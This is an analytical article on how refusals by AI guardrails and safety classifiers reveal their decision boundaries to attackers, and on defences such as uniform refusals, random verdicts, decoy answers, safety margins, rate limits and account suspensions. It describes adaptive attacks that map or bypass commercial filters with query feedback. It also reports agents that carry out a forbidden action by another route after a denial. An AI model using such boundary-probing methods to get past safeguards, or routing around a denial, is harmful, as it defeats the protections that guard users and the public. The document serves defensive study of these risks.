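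The tests included a version of this scenario. With the fixed message, the agent failed to make the rent increase in all five attempts. With messages of the third kind, it succeeded in four. In one of those four, the agent first picked the wrong payment, a Spotify subscription, and learned from the guardrail's message which one was the rent.

### Training the guardrail against an attacker

Man and colleagues gave the guardrail a library of written instructions and revised the library over several rounds, without retraining the underlying model. Some instructions covered which actions to reject, and others covered how to word a rejection. The attacker had its own library of tactics, and the attacker and guardrail took turns improving.

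The practice tasks came in 65 pairs, each with a legitimate goal and a harmful one in the same setting. A guardrail that rejected everything would stop every attack but fail every legitimate task, so it would score badly. The attacker made five attempts at each harmful goal and could read all the messages from earlier attempts. A program checked what had changed in the simulated environment. If an attack succeeded after a rejection, a language model reviewed the record to work out whether the decision or the message was to blame.

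A guardrail that trains only against the newest attacker may become weak against older ones. Suppose attacker A succeeds 40% of the time against guardrail 1 and 20% against guardrail 2, and attacker B's rates are reversed. Training against A alone would favour guardrail 2, even though B beats it twice as often as A does. The researchers therefore kept all earlier versions and chose opponents by the maximin rule, which picks the mix with the best worst-case result. In this example, the attacker's best mix is half A and half B, which succeeds 30% of the time against either guardrail.

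One instruction from this training covers confidential lists, such as approved payment destinations. The guardrail may report that the requested destination is not on the list, but it must not confirm or deny any others, because a long enough series of denials would reveal the list.

### Silence, explanations and learned messages

The main comparison used 474 scenarios with an honest user. The attacker had five attempts at each scenario and needed only one to succeed. All the versions in the table used the same agent, and all the guardrails used the same underlying model.

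| Guardrail | Attack success rate | Legitimate tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% |
| Fixed message | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Explanations limited by hand-written rules | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Learned decisions and messages | 31.1% | 68.4% |
| Learned against an attacker who couldn't read the messages | 39.5% | 61.9% |

Under the hand-written rules, the guardrail was not supposed to reveal how it detects attacks or suggest steps that an attacker could satisfy just by claiming something. The attacker still succeeded about 43 more times with explanations than with the fixed message, while users completed only about seven more tasks. If the scenarios are independent, the difference in successful attacks is about three standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. The difference in completed tasks is about half a standard error and could easily be due to chance.

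The learned guardrail was about as secure as the silent one, and its task completion rate was 9.8 percentage points higher, but only when the attacker used in training could read the guardrail's messages. Otherwise, the attack success rate was no better than with the hand-written rules.

Some of the harm from explanations may not depend on attackers reading them. Man and colleagues repeated the comparison on AgentDojo, an older set of tests with attacks fixed in advance, and explanations still raised the attack success rate from 1.2% to 2.7%. The increase was six times as large in percentage points when attackers could adapt, but smaller in proportion to the starting rate, so the two results don't show how much of the harm came from adaptation. One possible reason for the increase on AgentDojo is that a message can mislead the agent itself. Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found in *From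 Denial to Detour* that well-meant advice next to a denial can lead an agent to carry out the forbidden action another way, even when there is no attacker.

### Changing only the messages

The learned guardrail in the table differs from the silent one in both its decisions and its messages. In a separate test, Man and colleagues kept the learned decisions and changed only the messages. Replacing the fixed message with learned ones raised the share of tasks completed under attack from 60.1% to 86.1%, while the attack success rate hardly changed, from 22.6% to 22.1%. The guardrail also made fewer checks per completed task, 26.4 instead of 36.0. This test used a different guardrail model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its figures can't be compared with those in the table.

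The learned decisions did little to help honest users without the messages. Agents completed 64.0% of tasks under a guardrail with neither, slightly more than under the one with learned decisions and a fixed message. Man and colleagues explain this by saying that the learned decisions left the legitimate part of a task open, but the fixed message didn't tell the agent which part that was.

A message can therefore help an honest user a great deal without measurably helping an attacker. It is less clear how far this applies to chatbots. The guardrail could safely return the message "you asked to change the amount, not the recipient" because it had access to the real user's request. If the person asking a chatbot about a pathogen is the attacker, anything that helps the user also helps the attacker. The researchers tested 203 scenarios in which the requester was the attacker, and their guardrail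 let through fewer attacks than its competitors. However, they compared silence with explanations only in the scenarios with an honest user.

They also trained each learned version only once, so another training run might give different results. The fixed-message and hand-written versions needed no training. The attacker adapted during the tests but had no chance to practise against the finished guardrail beforehand. The experiments varied how the guardrail worded its rejections, not how many risk levels a user could distinguish, so they don't measure what a graded response reveals.

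### Explanations without an adaptive attacker

Explanations look much safer when the attacks are fixed in advance. In *MetaPermit*, Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of denial on 70 cases. Agents completed 60% of tasks when they were told which condition had failed, 53% when they were told only that the guardrail had denied the action, and 50% when they were told nothing. No attack succeeded with either kind of message, and two succeeded without one. But these attackers had no way to use what the messages revealed, so this test alone doesn't show that explanations are safe.

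Results on fixed attacks can be misleading. TS-Guard, an existing guardrail that gives its analysis of each action it rejects, held the attack success rate for one agent to 5.3% on AgentDojo. The rate was 54.6% against Man and colleagues' adaptive attacker. That attacker also had more attempts and could rewrite the user's messages, so adaptation doesn't explain the whole difference.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) used fixed logical rules to approve or deny an agent's actions. Agents recovered 48 actions when a denial named the broken rule and gave a hint, compared with 34 after a bare denial. Four of the five models also completed more tasks with the explanations, but the largest model completed fewer. These tasks had no attacker, and the tests with attacks used only the version with explanations.

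Explanations may be less risky with this kind of guardrail, because it checks its rules against the service's own records. An attacker who learns that the customer must confirm a payment can't satisfy the rule just by claiming that the customer has done so. Spammers faced the same difficulty with SpamAssassin's blocklist rule.

### Attacks on commercial filters

Two studies of commercial chatbots suggest that determined attackers need little feedback. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025), Yao, Xia and colleagues reported approximating the guardrails of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 with a rule-matching rate above 92%, for less than $85 in API fees per system. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) that one bit of feedback per query was enough to defeat classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI. The attacks took about 660,000 queries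 for Anthropic and 800,000 for OpenAI, on accounts exempt from bans, and both companies have since developed defences.

Any surrogate that matches the filter on most inputs may still make errors near the decision boundary. The second result is more worrying for a company that relies on uniform refusals, because the attackers saw only whether the filter had blocked each input. But hundreds of thousands of queries are hard to hide from a stateful filter, which takes earlier queries into account. Uniform refusals may still be useful if they make an attack longer, because the company then has more time to notice it.

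### Is there a stable threshold to learn?

The mathematical results on spam filters assume that a filter always gives the same verdict on the same input. An attacker also benefits if similar requests get similar responses, because what they learn from one request then applies to the next. Real systems often give different verdicts on the same input and different responses to similar requests.

Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six open-source filters in *Guarding the Meaning*. The filters score an AI's answer for safety from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with a threshold of 0.5. They reworded answers without changing the meaning and scored them again. In one example, a filter gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, so it classified the second refusal as unsafe.

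Depending on the filter, 24% to 83% of answers that first scored between 0.25 and 0.75 had at least one rewording that fell on the other side of the threshold. That share was under 1% for answers that first scored 0.75 or more. It was 36% to 75% for those that scored 0.25 or less, although the round percentages for some filters suggest that there were few such answers. The threshold in this experiment was fixed and known to everyone, but knowing it wouldn't have been enough to predict which wording would pass.

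The researchers then trained the filters to give all rewordings of an answer similar scores, which cut the average rate of changed verdicts by 45% to 81%. Such a filter would treat honest users more consistently, but its more regular boundary might also be easier to learn from a small number of queries. The researchers didn't test this possibility.

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, studied refusals by chatbot models themselves. They reworded 2,000 harmless prompts in five ways each and kept about 10,000 prompts after quality checks. For each prompt a model refused, they found the five most similar prompts it had answered. They calculated a "confusion" score from three measures of how differently the model had processed the refused prompt and the answered ones, and counted a score of 0.75 or more as severe. The table shows six of the nine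 models.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Refusals with severe confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 41.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 40.9% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.4% |

Mistral 7B refused 499 prompts and Qwen 3 8B refused 500, but their confusion rates differed about a hundredfold. A model's refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to how orderly its boundary is. In a closer look at Mistral 7B, about 28% of refusals of risky-sounding rewordings showed severe confusion, compared with 59% for close rewordings that sounded safe. The model may be more consistent about the requests that matter most for safety.

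The confusion score is only indirect evidence because it doesn't count how often two versions of the same prompt got different responses. The five comparison prompts didn't have to be rewordings of the refused one, and the rewordings had to pass only a fairly loose similarity test. All the prompts were also harmless, so the study can't show how stable the boundary is for dangerous requests.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) provides more direct evidence that wording matters. In conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition, models refused requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests without them.

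### The same request on another day

A model can also respond differently to the same prompt. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models 20 times each, varying the random seed and the setting that controls how random the responses are. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got more than one kind of response (refusal, partial answer or full answer). Even with the randomness setting at zero, 5% to 12% did, although some of those differences were errors by the model that classified the responses. Responses varied most for requests about copyright and least for requests about self-harm.

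Other tests support this. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that rerunning the same prompts with no deliberate randomness changed 1.0% to 4.3% of the verdicts on whether a model had refused. Language models used as guardrails can be even less consistent. When Ma and colleagues asked one to approve or deny 50 proposed actions, 20 times each, it gave the same verdict every time for only 32% of them.

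This variation makes a boundary harder to map but doesn't protect it, because anyone can use more queries to repeat a request and see which response is most common. In Larsen's tests on one model, a single response matched the most common one 92.5% of the time, and ten responses were enough to get above 97%. Randomness can also help an attacker who learns nothing about the boundary. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time, independently on each try, the chance of at least one non-refusal in ten tries is about 65%.

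Companies also change their systems. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that the refusal rates of four of the five monitored systems changed over time, often without announcement. The fifth, OpenAI's moderation service, stayed constant between published updates. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), a model began to refuse two questions about veterinary ethics between June and August, even though the researchers had requested the same version both times. The company states in its documentation that it may change the software around the model, including the safety classifiers.

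An attacker who probes a chatbot usually sees a mixture of blocks by a separate classifier and refusals by the model itself. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on 7,664 mostly harmless prompts, a classifier stopped Claude Opus 5 from answering 794 times and the model itself refused 790 times. A separate classifier probably has a fairly steady boundary until the company retrains it, as OpenAI's moderation service seems to. The model's own refusals are likely to be less consistent. An attacker who can't tell the two apart will find the combined boundary harder to learn than the classifier's alone.

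### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have given attackers the same filter and number of queries while varying only how many levels of response they could see. Man and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, and Sankar and colleagues varied the content of rejections instead. Kaneko and Baldwin didn't compare levels of response either.

Researchers usually propose graded responses for benefits that don't depend on how much an attacker could learn from the extra levels. *Contextual Candour* (2026) argues that a chatbot with confidential information should sometimes give a general answer instead of refusing, so that people with limited access still get some help. It leaves deliberate attacks to other defences. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, uses three levels of response to avoid choosing between too many false positives and too many missed attacks.

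Graded responses may not reliably indicate which prompts are riskier. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 18 leading models on biology prompts in several tiers of risk. Overall, the models refused more often as the risk increased, but GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the harmless prompts and 51.9% of the borderline ones. An attacker who took each refusal from that model as a sign of higher risk would often be wrong.

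A suitable experiment would freeze one filter and its thresholds, then give two groups of attackers the same number of queries. One group would see every level of response, from a full answer through cautious and fallback answers to a refusal. The other would get an identical refusal whenever the filter didn't allow a full answer. Only full answers would count as successes, since the first group might otherwise get credit for partly useful fallback answers that the second group never received. The filter could guard an arbitrary set of harmless topics, so that the researchers could publish their results without helping anyone bypass a real safeguard. They would also need to repeat the test on several filters, because the value of the extra levels depends on how closely each filter's scores track what the attacker is trying to change.

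## Making the response less informative

Without that experiment, a company has to judge each way of hiding information by theory and what has happened in other fields. The simplest is to remove visible differences between responses, as shops do when they show the same message for different kinds of card payment failure.

### Fewer kinds of response

The payments company Stripe sends a shop a code for each failed payment, with advice on what to tell the customer. If the card has expired or the customer mistyped its security code, the shop can say so. But if Stripe suspects fraud or someone has reported the card stolen, the shop should show the same generic decline that customers get when a bank gives no reason. Criminals test stolen card numbers in bulk, and Stripe's *What is card testing fraud?* explains that they can learn a card is real even from a declined payment if the decline comes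 with a specific reason.

The generic message hides a suspicion of fraud because many other problems can trigger it. The shop still has the detailed code for its own records, and an honest customer can call the bank, which can check who they are. A chatbot company can't resolve a false positive as easily, because knowing who a user is doesn't show what they will do with an answer about pathogens.

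For a safety filter, the same approach means dropping labels and merging levels. The API for Fable 5 usually names one of five categories when it blocks a request. If all five were equally likely, the label would add about 2.3 bits (log₂ 5) to what the block reveals. Without the label, an attacker would have a harder time telling which classifier had fired. Replacing fallbacks with refusals would also stop the attacker from using fallbacks to rank failed attempts.

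The attacker would still see whether they got an answer or a refusal, however the refusal was worded, and that gives them up to 1 bit of information per query. The UK's AI Security Institute defeated two companies' classifiers using only that information, so a company can't count on a uniform refusal to stop an attack.

### Random verdicts

A company can make that last bit less reliable by adding noise. Suppose a filter reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, and the attacker picks requests that have an even chance of a block. Each verdict would otherwise carry 1 bit. The reversals reduce this to

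1 − H₂(0.1) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

where H₂(0.1) is the entropy of an event with a probability of 10%. An attacker who makes the best use of every response therefore needs about 1.9 times as many queries. In the bisection example, the ten missing bits would take at least 19 responses instead of ten. Even a crude attacker, who sends each query five times and goes with the majority, would need only 50 queries and would have about an 8% chance of taking a wrong step somewhere.

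The company would get one decision in ten wrong while less than doubling the attacker's work. A filter that now refuses 50 requests in 100,000 would refuse about 10,000, nearly all of them harmless. It would also let through a tenth of the harmful requests it now catches, so an attacker could get an answer by repeating a blocked request.

The company could add noise only in the safe direction, by refusing some requests it would have answered but never answering one it would have blocked. This hides even less, because the attacker knows that every answer reflects the filter's real decision. If the company refuses 10% of the requests it would have answered, each response still carries about 0.76 bits.

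### Noise in watermark detectors

Engineers tried randomness much earlier to protect watermarks, which are faint patterns hidden in images, music or films. A home recorder with a watermark detector can refuse to copy a marked film. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017) point out in *Fraternal Twins* that such a detector does the same job as a two-class filter, because it uses a decision boundary to separate marked from unmarked material.

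*Device for optically scanning a record carrier*, a patent application by Linnartz, Maes and colleagues that Philips filed in 1998, proposed blurring a watermark detector's threshold. The detector multiplies each pixel of an image by the corresponding value of the watermark and adds up the results. An ordinary detector reports a watermark whenever this sum exceeds a threshold. An attacker can alter an image until its sum is close to the threshold, observe which further changes alter the verdict, and so learn enough to remove the watermark with little visible damage.

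The proposed detector has two thresholds, y₁ and y₂. It always reports a watermark above y₂ and never below y₁, and in between it decides at random. A 50% chance throughout the band would be a poor choice, because an attacker who gradually weakened a marked image would soon see the first "no watermark" and know that the image had just entered the band. Linnartz and colleagues therefore made the probability rise smoothly and found that this curve worked best:

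P(watermark reported) = ½ − ½ cos(π(y − y₁)/(y₂ − y₁))

For example, with thresholds of 40 and 60, the chance of a positive report is 15% for an image that scores 45, 50% for one that scores 50, and 85% for one that scores 55.

An attacker can average this noise away by testing the same image many times. If an image gets 90 positive verdicts out of 100, it is probably near the top of the band. The patent's remedy is to calculate the random number from the image itself, using a hash function, which turns any input into a short number. The same image then gets the same verdict every time, so the attacker can't learn by repeating the test that the chance of a positive verdict was 90%.

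Noise fixed in this way protects only against exact repetition. An image that differs by one pixel can get a new random number, so the detector's verdicts still vary across nearly identical images. The patent claims that the randomised detector increases an attacker's work "by several orders of magnitude", but gives no test results to support this.

Later designs randomised the calculation instead of the final verdict. In *Randomized detection for spread-spectrum watermarking*, Venkatesan and Jakubowski (2005) proposed a detector that secretly picks several random subsets of the data, tests each for the watermark, and takes the median result. In *Sensitivity Analysis Attacks Against Randomized Detectors*, El Choubassi and Moulin (2007) reported a successful attack on randomised detectors and concluded that this family of watermarks was still insecure.

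### When randomness is worth its cost

Noise has drawbacks even when it works, so a defender needs to know how much to add. Vorobeychik and Li (2014) studied this mathematically in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*. They first proved that if a defender can efficiently learn a classifier from data, an attacker can efficiently copy it. The defender's task is at least as hard because the chosen family of models may not contain one that matches the truth exactly. The attacker is copying a classifier that belongs to that family, so an exact match exists. However, like other measures of fidelity, this result concerns accuracy on typical inputs, so the copy may still make errors near the boundary.

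A defender can interfere with the copying by keeping two classifiers and choosing between them at random for each input. Suppose they disagree on a share Δ of inputs, and the defender uses the first with probability p. The attacker's best copy is then wrong on this share of inputs:

Δ × min(p, 1 − p)

The attacker's error is largest when the defender uses each classifier half the time, but accurate classifiers can't disagree often. If one is wrong on 2% of inputs and the other on 4%, they disagree on at most 6%, so the attacker's copy is wrong at most 3% of the time. Vorobeychik and Li found this with pairs of spam filters trained on Enron's email. Randomising between two filters made copying harder, but the advantage faded as the filters learned from more data and became more alike.

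The best amount of randomness depends on the kind of attack. In a targeted attack, the attacker looks for one input that defeats a particular classifier, and in this model that input also defeats the other classifier with probability 1 − Δ. Vorobeychik and Li proved that the defender should use each classifier half the time against such an attack, even if one is more accurate. Against indiscriminate attacks, such as bulk spam, the defender should usually use the more accurate classifier every time.

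Someone trying to get weapons information is making a targeted attack, so under the theory, an even split is best. But with Δ at 6%, the attacker still succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2, or 97%. The calculation also covers only one attempt. If the filter picks a classifier again for each attempt, an attacker whose request defeats one of the two will probably get through after a few tries.

Randomising the threshold may do more. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý et al., 2014) analysed a network intrusion detector and found that random thresholds force a rational attacker to use less efficient attacks, and that they substantially lower the defender's expected loss. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) derived a similar classifier from a more general theory.

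Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack's value to the attacker equals its risk score, which the attacker can choose. With a fixed threshold of 70, the attacker chooses 69. If the filter instead draws a threshold between 50 and 70 for each request, an attack that scores 69 gets through only 5% of the time, so its expected value is about 3.5. The attacker does best by staying just under 50, where every attack gets through. A fixed threshold of 50 would also keep the attacker under 50, but it would block every harmless request that scored between 50 and 70, while the random threshold blocks about half of them.

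This argument also depends on limiting retries. If failed attempts have no consequences, the attacker can keep sending the request that scores 69 and expect to succeed after about 20 tries.

### Waiting before acting

A company can also delay its response to a request. Online game companies often detect a cheating program, wait for weeks, and then ban its users all at once in a "ban wave". An immediate ban would show the program's developers which version the game had detected, and so which change had given it away. After a ban wave, they know that something they did in the past few weeks was detectable, but they have many changes to check.

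The delay hurts attackers most when each test depends on the result of the last. The ten steps of a bisection take minutes if verdicts are immediate, but 300 days if verdicts come only in waves 30 days apart. An attacker could get all the information from a single wave by testing every position at once, but with 1,024 positions that would take about a thousand accounts.

The drawback of this secrecy is that cheaters keep playing until the next wave of bans. That may be acceptable in a game, but a chatbot company can't let a dangerous answer through to hide that it noticed the request. It has to block the answer immediately, so it can delay only what happens to the account, such as a warning, a stricter filter or a ban.

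Anthropic lists offline monitoring, which happens outside the live conversation, among the safeguards that accompany its classifiers. If such a review leads to a ban days later, neither an attacker nor a wrongly banned customer will have much idea which request caused it.

### Decoy answers

Besides adding noise and delay, a company can give attackers false feedback. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), first made public in October 2025, proposes sending some attackers a decoy that looks like a successful jailbreak. The defense targets programs that repeatedly rewrite a harmful request until an automatic judge reports that the model has complied. If the judge mistakes the decoy for a real answer, the program stops searching.

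The defence first uses a language model to check whether the chatbot has refused a request. If so, a second model writes a decoy, an answer that looks harmful but contains nothing useful. This model receives only a short summary of the request, which makes it less likely to produce something dangerous by accident. A third model then acts as the attacker's judge and sends the decoy back for rewriting until it looks convincing or the system runs out of attempts. Many decoys are meaningless strings that the system presents as encoded instructions.

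Zhao and colleagues tested the defence on six chatbot models with four attack programs and four sets of harmful requests. The average attack success rate fell by between 11 and 61 percentage points, depending on the model. The smallest drop was for GPT-5 mini, which was already the hardest to attack, from 19% to about 8%. The average rate fell from 34% to under 1% for the weakest attack program, and from 85% to 42% for the strongest, which spreads its attempts over a conversation.

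Decoys also helped when added to an existing filter. The strongest attack program succeeded 15% of the time on average against GPT-4.1 mini with a filter that checks answers, and adding decoys cut this to under 1%. Zhao and colleagues explain that a filter with decoys may need to catch only one attempt, rather than every attempt as an ordinary filter must, because the program stops when it receives the decoy.

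They also offer evidence that ordinary refusals help attackers. Among attacks that eventually got past an input filter, 12% succeeded on the first attempt, 36% by the third, 80% by the fourth and 100% by the fifth. The total reaches 100% only because the test excluded attacks that never succeeded. If each attempt had the same chance of success, the fourth would have produced no more successes than the first, but it produced over three times as many (44% against 12%). Later attempts were therefore probably better, but the test had no comparison group that learned nothing from refusals, so it can't show that refusals caused the improvement.

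The large drops in success rates depend on attackers trusting their judges. Two stronger judges rated the decoys 4.8 and 4.5 out of 5 for compliance, so the deception can work on capable models. But Zhao and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew about the decoys. If such an attacker can recognise a decoy, they learn the same thing from it as from a refusal. If they can't, they have to check every apparent success, which would be a burden in a field such as biology, where checking may take laboratory work. Zhao and colleagues also took their success rates from the attack programs' own reports, and they don't explain how they separated decoys from real successes.

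Decoys can also mislead honest users, because the system produces one after any refusal, including a mistaken one. If the filter wrongly flagged a nurse's question about an overdose, the reply might look like an answer but contain nothing useful. The nurse would have known to look elsewhere after an open refusal.

Zhao and colleagues report no loss of usefulness, but they tested this with instructions on things like formatting and word counts. Models have little reason to refuse those, so the result doesn't cover people whose harmless requests the system refuses. Users also object when a company hides what it is doing. Understanding AI reported that after a backlash in June 2026, Anthropic dropped a safeguard that silently weakened some of Fable 5's answers and adopted a visible fallback instead.

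### A wider safety margin

The defences so far try to hide the boundary. A company can instead move the boundary so that finding it is less useful.

Anthropic explained this approach with diagrams when it brought Fable 5 back in July 2026. The diagrams show cybersecurity requests along a line from clearly harmless through ambiguous to clearly harmful. The filter blocks everything beyond a point inside the harmless region. The stretch between that point and the first ambiguous requests is the safety margin, which Anthropic made much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

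Suppose that requests become dangerous at a score of 70 on an invented scale. If the filter's threshold is also 70, a request that barely passes may be almost dangerous, and it could be fully dangerous if the filter scored it slightly too low. If the threshold is 40, a request that barely passes is probably harmless. An attacker who finds one learns where the threshold is, but gets only an answer that the company would have liked to give anyway.

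Three more rows of the diagrams show how far minor, narrow and universal bypasses reach along the line. A minor bypass reaches only the margin or, sometimes, the ambiguous requests. Anthropic considered all the bypasses of Fable 5 reported by the end of June to be minor.

Anthropic's main evidence concerned the bypass that Amazon researchers had reported. The company found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same software flaws. One flaw came with code showing how to exploit it, which every model the company tested could also produce. This supports the view that the bypass had reached only the margin, although Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion. The US government had taken the report seriously enough to impose export controls on the model, though it later lifted them.

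The diagrams assume that a request's position on the line matches its real danger, but a bypass gives a dangerous request a low score. In the example, a request that deserves a 90 has to score 39 to get past the wide margin, compared with 69 to get past a filter with no margin. Scoring 39 is probably harder, but the diagrams don't show how much harder, and a request disguised well enough to score as harmless would get past either threshold.

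A wide margin also makes the company's monitoring harder. It moves the boundary into ordinary work, where honest users run into it every day, so someone probing it there on purpose looks much like a programmer whose harmless requests keep getting blocked.

### What the August 2026 update showed

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked and narrowed that filter in August 2026. Anthropic's diagram of the change shows the boundary moving closer to the ambiguous requests but staying within the harmless region, leaving a smaller margin. Fable 5 now usually answers questions about symptoms and lab results, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model.

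Biology fallbacks fell by about 85%, so many more requests now get through. The margin may not have shrunk by the same proportion, because a few common kinds of question may have caused most of the fallbacks. The drop also doesn't measure how well the new filter resists attack, and Anthropic published no success rates for attackers against the old and new versions.

The filter's resistance to attack could have risen or fallen. A request that barely passes is now closer to dual-use research, so it may be more useful to an attacker. But a classifier that separates harmless from dual-use work more accurately may be harder to fool, and anyone who had probed the old boundary has to start again.

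The update probably also made each response more informative. When a filter blocks nearly every biology request, a block reveals little about the request beyond its topic. Suppose the old filter blocked 95% of such requests, which is a guess at what "almost all" means. An average response then carried about 0.29 bits. If blocks fell by 85%, the new filter would block about 14%, and an average response would carry about 0.59 bits. The filter became more useful to honest users because it began to distinguish between biology requests, and an attacker can observe those distinctions too.

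### What a filter can keep secret

In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured the system. This idea, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, means that a cipher's security should depend only on its key. An army can replace a stolen key in minutes, but replacing the design requires new machines and new training for everyone who uses them.

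Linnartz and colleagues noted that manufacturers generally put the watermark detector in a tamper-proof box to hide how it worked, but attackers could still remove a watermark by watching the detector's output. By the same principle, a company should assume that attackers know its filter's general design, and should ask which of the remaining secrets work like a cryptographic key.

| Part of the filter | What outsiders can learn | How easily the company can replace it |
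|---|---|---|
| Policy on what to block | Most of it, if the company publishes it | Slowly, because honest users rely on it |
| General design | Much of it, from research papers | Slowly |
| Thresholds | Roughly where the boundary lies, not the number | At once, but only within a narrow range |
| Classifier's weights | An approximate copy, given enough queries | By retraining, which may take weeks |
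| Secret number behind any random choices | Nothing, if the company uses it properly | At once, with no loss of accuracy |
| Signs that trigger a later account review | Little until the company acts on them | Fairly easily |

Hiding the policy would hurt honest users more than attackers, who can find out which general subjects the filter covers with a few requests. Anthropic publishes a detailed list for cybersecurity, although it warns that the classifiers' behaviour may change.

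A threshold works poorly as a secret key. The company can change it at any time, but has few values to choose from because most would cause too many false positives or false negatives. Changing the threshold also doesn't change the filter's weights, so a spammer's good words would still lower a message's spam score.

Only the secret number behind the filter's random choices really works like a key, because the company can pick it from a vast range and replace it every day without making the filter less accurate. But it protects only the noise, which adds little security unless the company also limits retries.

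The weights are worth keeping secret, but unlike a good cipher's key, they gradually leak through the filter's ordinary responses. Retraining makes some of the leaked information out of date, but a new classifier trained on similar data probably shares some of the old one's weaknesses.

A leak also matters less once other tools can do what the filter blocks. Anthropic's draft scale for rating bypasses uses the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model find the flaw before then would have been severe, but the same bypass would score zero today because every security scanner can detect the flaw. A filter for that kind of knowledge only needs to work until the knowledge is common, whereas instructions for growing a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades.

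How long a filter's thresholds stay secret also depends on how fast an attacker can send queries. The UK institute's attack on Anthropic's classifier took about 660,000 queries. Sending that many would take nearly two years at 1,000 a day, but less than eight days at one a second, which may be too little time for the company to retrain the classifier.

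## Limiting and watching repeated queries

Mapping a filter's decision boundary takes many queries, and the useful ones are often blocked. A company can therefore act on the sequence of queries, even if each response reveals little. It can charge for blocked requests, limit their rate, suspend accounts that make too many, or compare requests across accounts.

### The trail an attacker leaves

An attacker learns most from requests that have a 50% chance of being blocked, and sending 100 of them leads to about 50 blocks. At the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's two-stage filter, an average user would have to send 100,000 requests to be blocked 50 times. An attacker can attract less attention by sending safer requests, but they learn less from each one.

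Some honest users work close to the boundary, though. If a filter wrongly blocks 10% of a security engineer's requests, the engineer reaches 50 blocks after about 500 requests. Retrying isn't proof of bad intent either, since Anthropic tells Fable 5 users that they can edit a blocked message and send it again. It's normal for a user to try a few variations on one request, but not thousands.

### Charging for refusals

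When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic didn't charge API customers for requests that the filter blocked before the model had written anything, so an attacker paid only for attempts that produced some output. The blocked requests didn't count against rate limits either.

Anthropic now charges for some of these refusals "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". According to its developer documentation, the charge applies to refusals for biology, development of competing AI models, and extraction of the model's reasoning. Refusals for cybersecurity and general harms are still free if they come before any output.

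The company chose the categories where false positives are rarest. Harmful requests are rare, so honest users can easily receive most of a filter's refusals and so pay most of the charges. The cybersecurity filter deliberately blocks a large fraction of low-risk work as a safety margin, so a charge there would fall on programmers doing that work. A charge for biology would have had the same problem at launch, when the filter blocked almost every biology request. The August update probably made that charge easier to justify.

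A filter with a low false positive rate can still hinder legitimate researchers. Anthropic counts a block as a false positive when the request falls outside what the filter is supposed to block, and dual-use biology research falls inside. If the filter blocks a vaccine researcher's question about a virus, the company may count that as a correct decision.

The charge for blocked requests is also small. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a starting price of $8 per million input tokens. At that price, a blocked request of 400 tokens costs about a third of a cent, and 50,000 of them cost $160. That won't stop a well-funded group, but payments can help a company connect accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists shared payment methods among the signs that one group of accounts was coordinated.

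### Rate limits and suspensions

Every refusal on the API now counts against the customer's rate limit, whether or not Anthropic charges for it. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, an attacker would need 100 days to send 100,000 queries from one account, but only one day from 100 accounts. The effectiveness of rate limits therefore depends on how well the company controls the creation of new accounts.

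Suspensions make an attacker use up accounts. Suppose an attack takes 100,000 queries, the filter blocks half of them, and the company suspends an account after 50 blocks:

accounts used = queries × share blocked / blocks allowed per account = 100,000 × 0.5 / 50 = 1,000

Each account lasts about 100 queries. The result changes in proportion to each number in the formula:

| Change to the example | Accounts used |
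|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| The company suspends after 10 blocks | 5,000 |
| The attack takes 660,000 queries | 6,600 |
| The company links accounts in groups of ten, counts their blocks together and suspends the whole group | 10,000 |

The third row uses the number of queries the UK's AI Security Institute made in its attack on Anthropic's classifier. The institute expects that repeated flags would probably get an ordinary account banned.

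How serious an obstacle it is to need 1,000 accounts depends on their price. At an invented price of $5 each, they would cost $5,000. An attacker using stolen accounts would still need 1,000, but these may cost less than new ones, and the suspensions would fall on their owners. A stolen account also gets around any identity check its owner has already passed.

Shared accounts can raise or lower the number of accounts an attack uses up. If honest users have already caused 30 of the 50 blocks permitted on each shared account, the attacker gets only 20 per account, and the attack uses up 2,500 accounts. If the company looks at the proportion of blocked requests instead, honest traffic hides the attacker, because 50 blocks are half of 100 requests but only 0.5% of 10,000.

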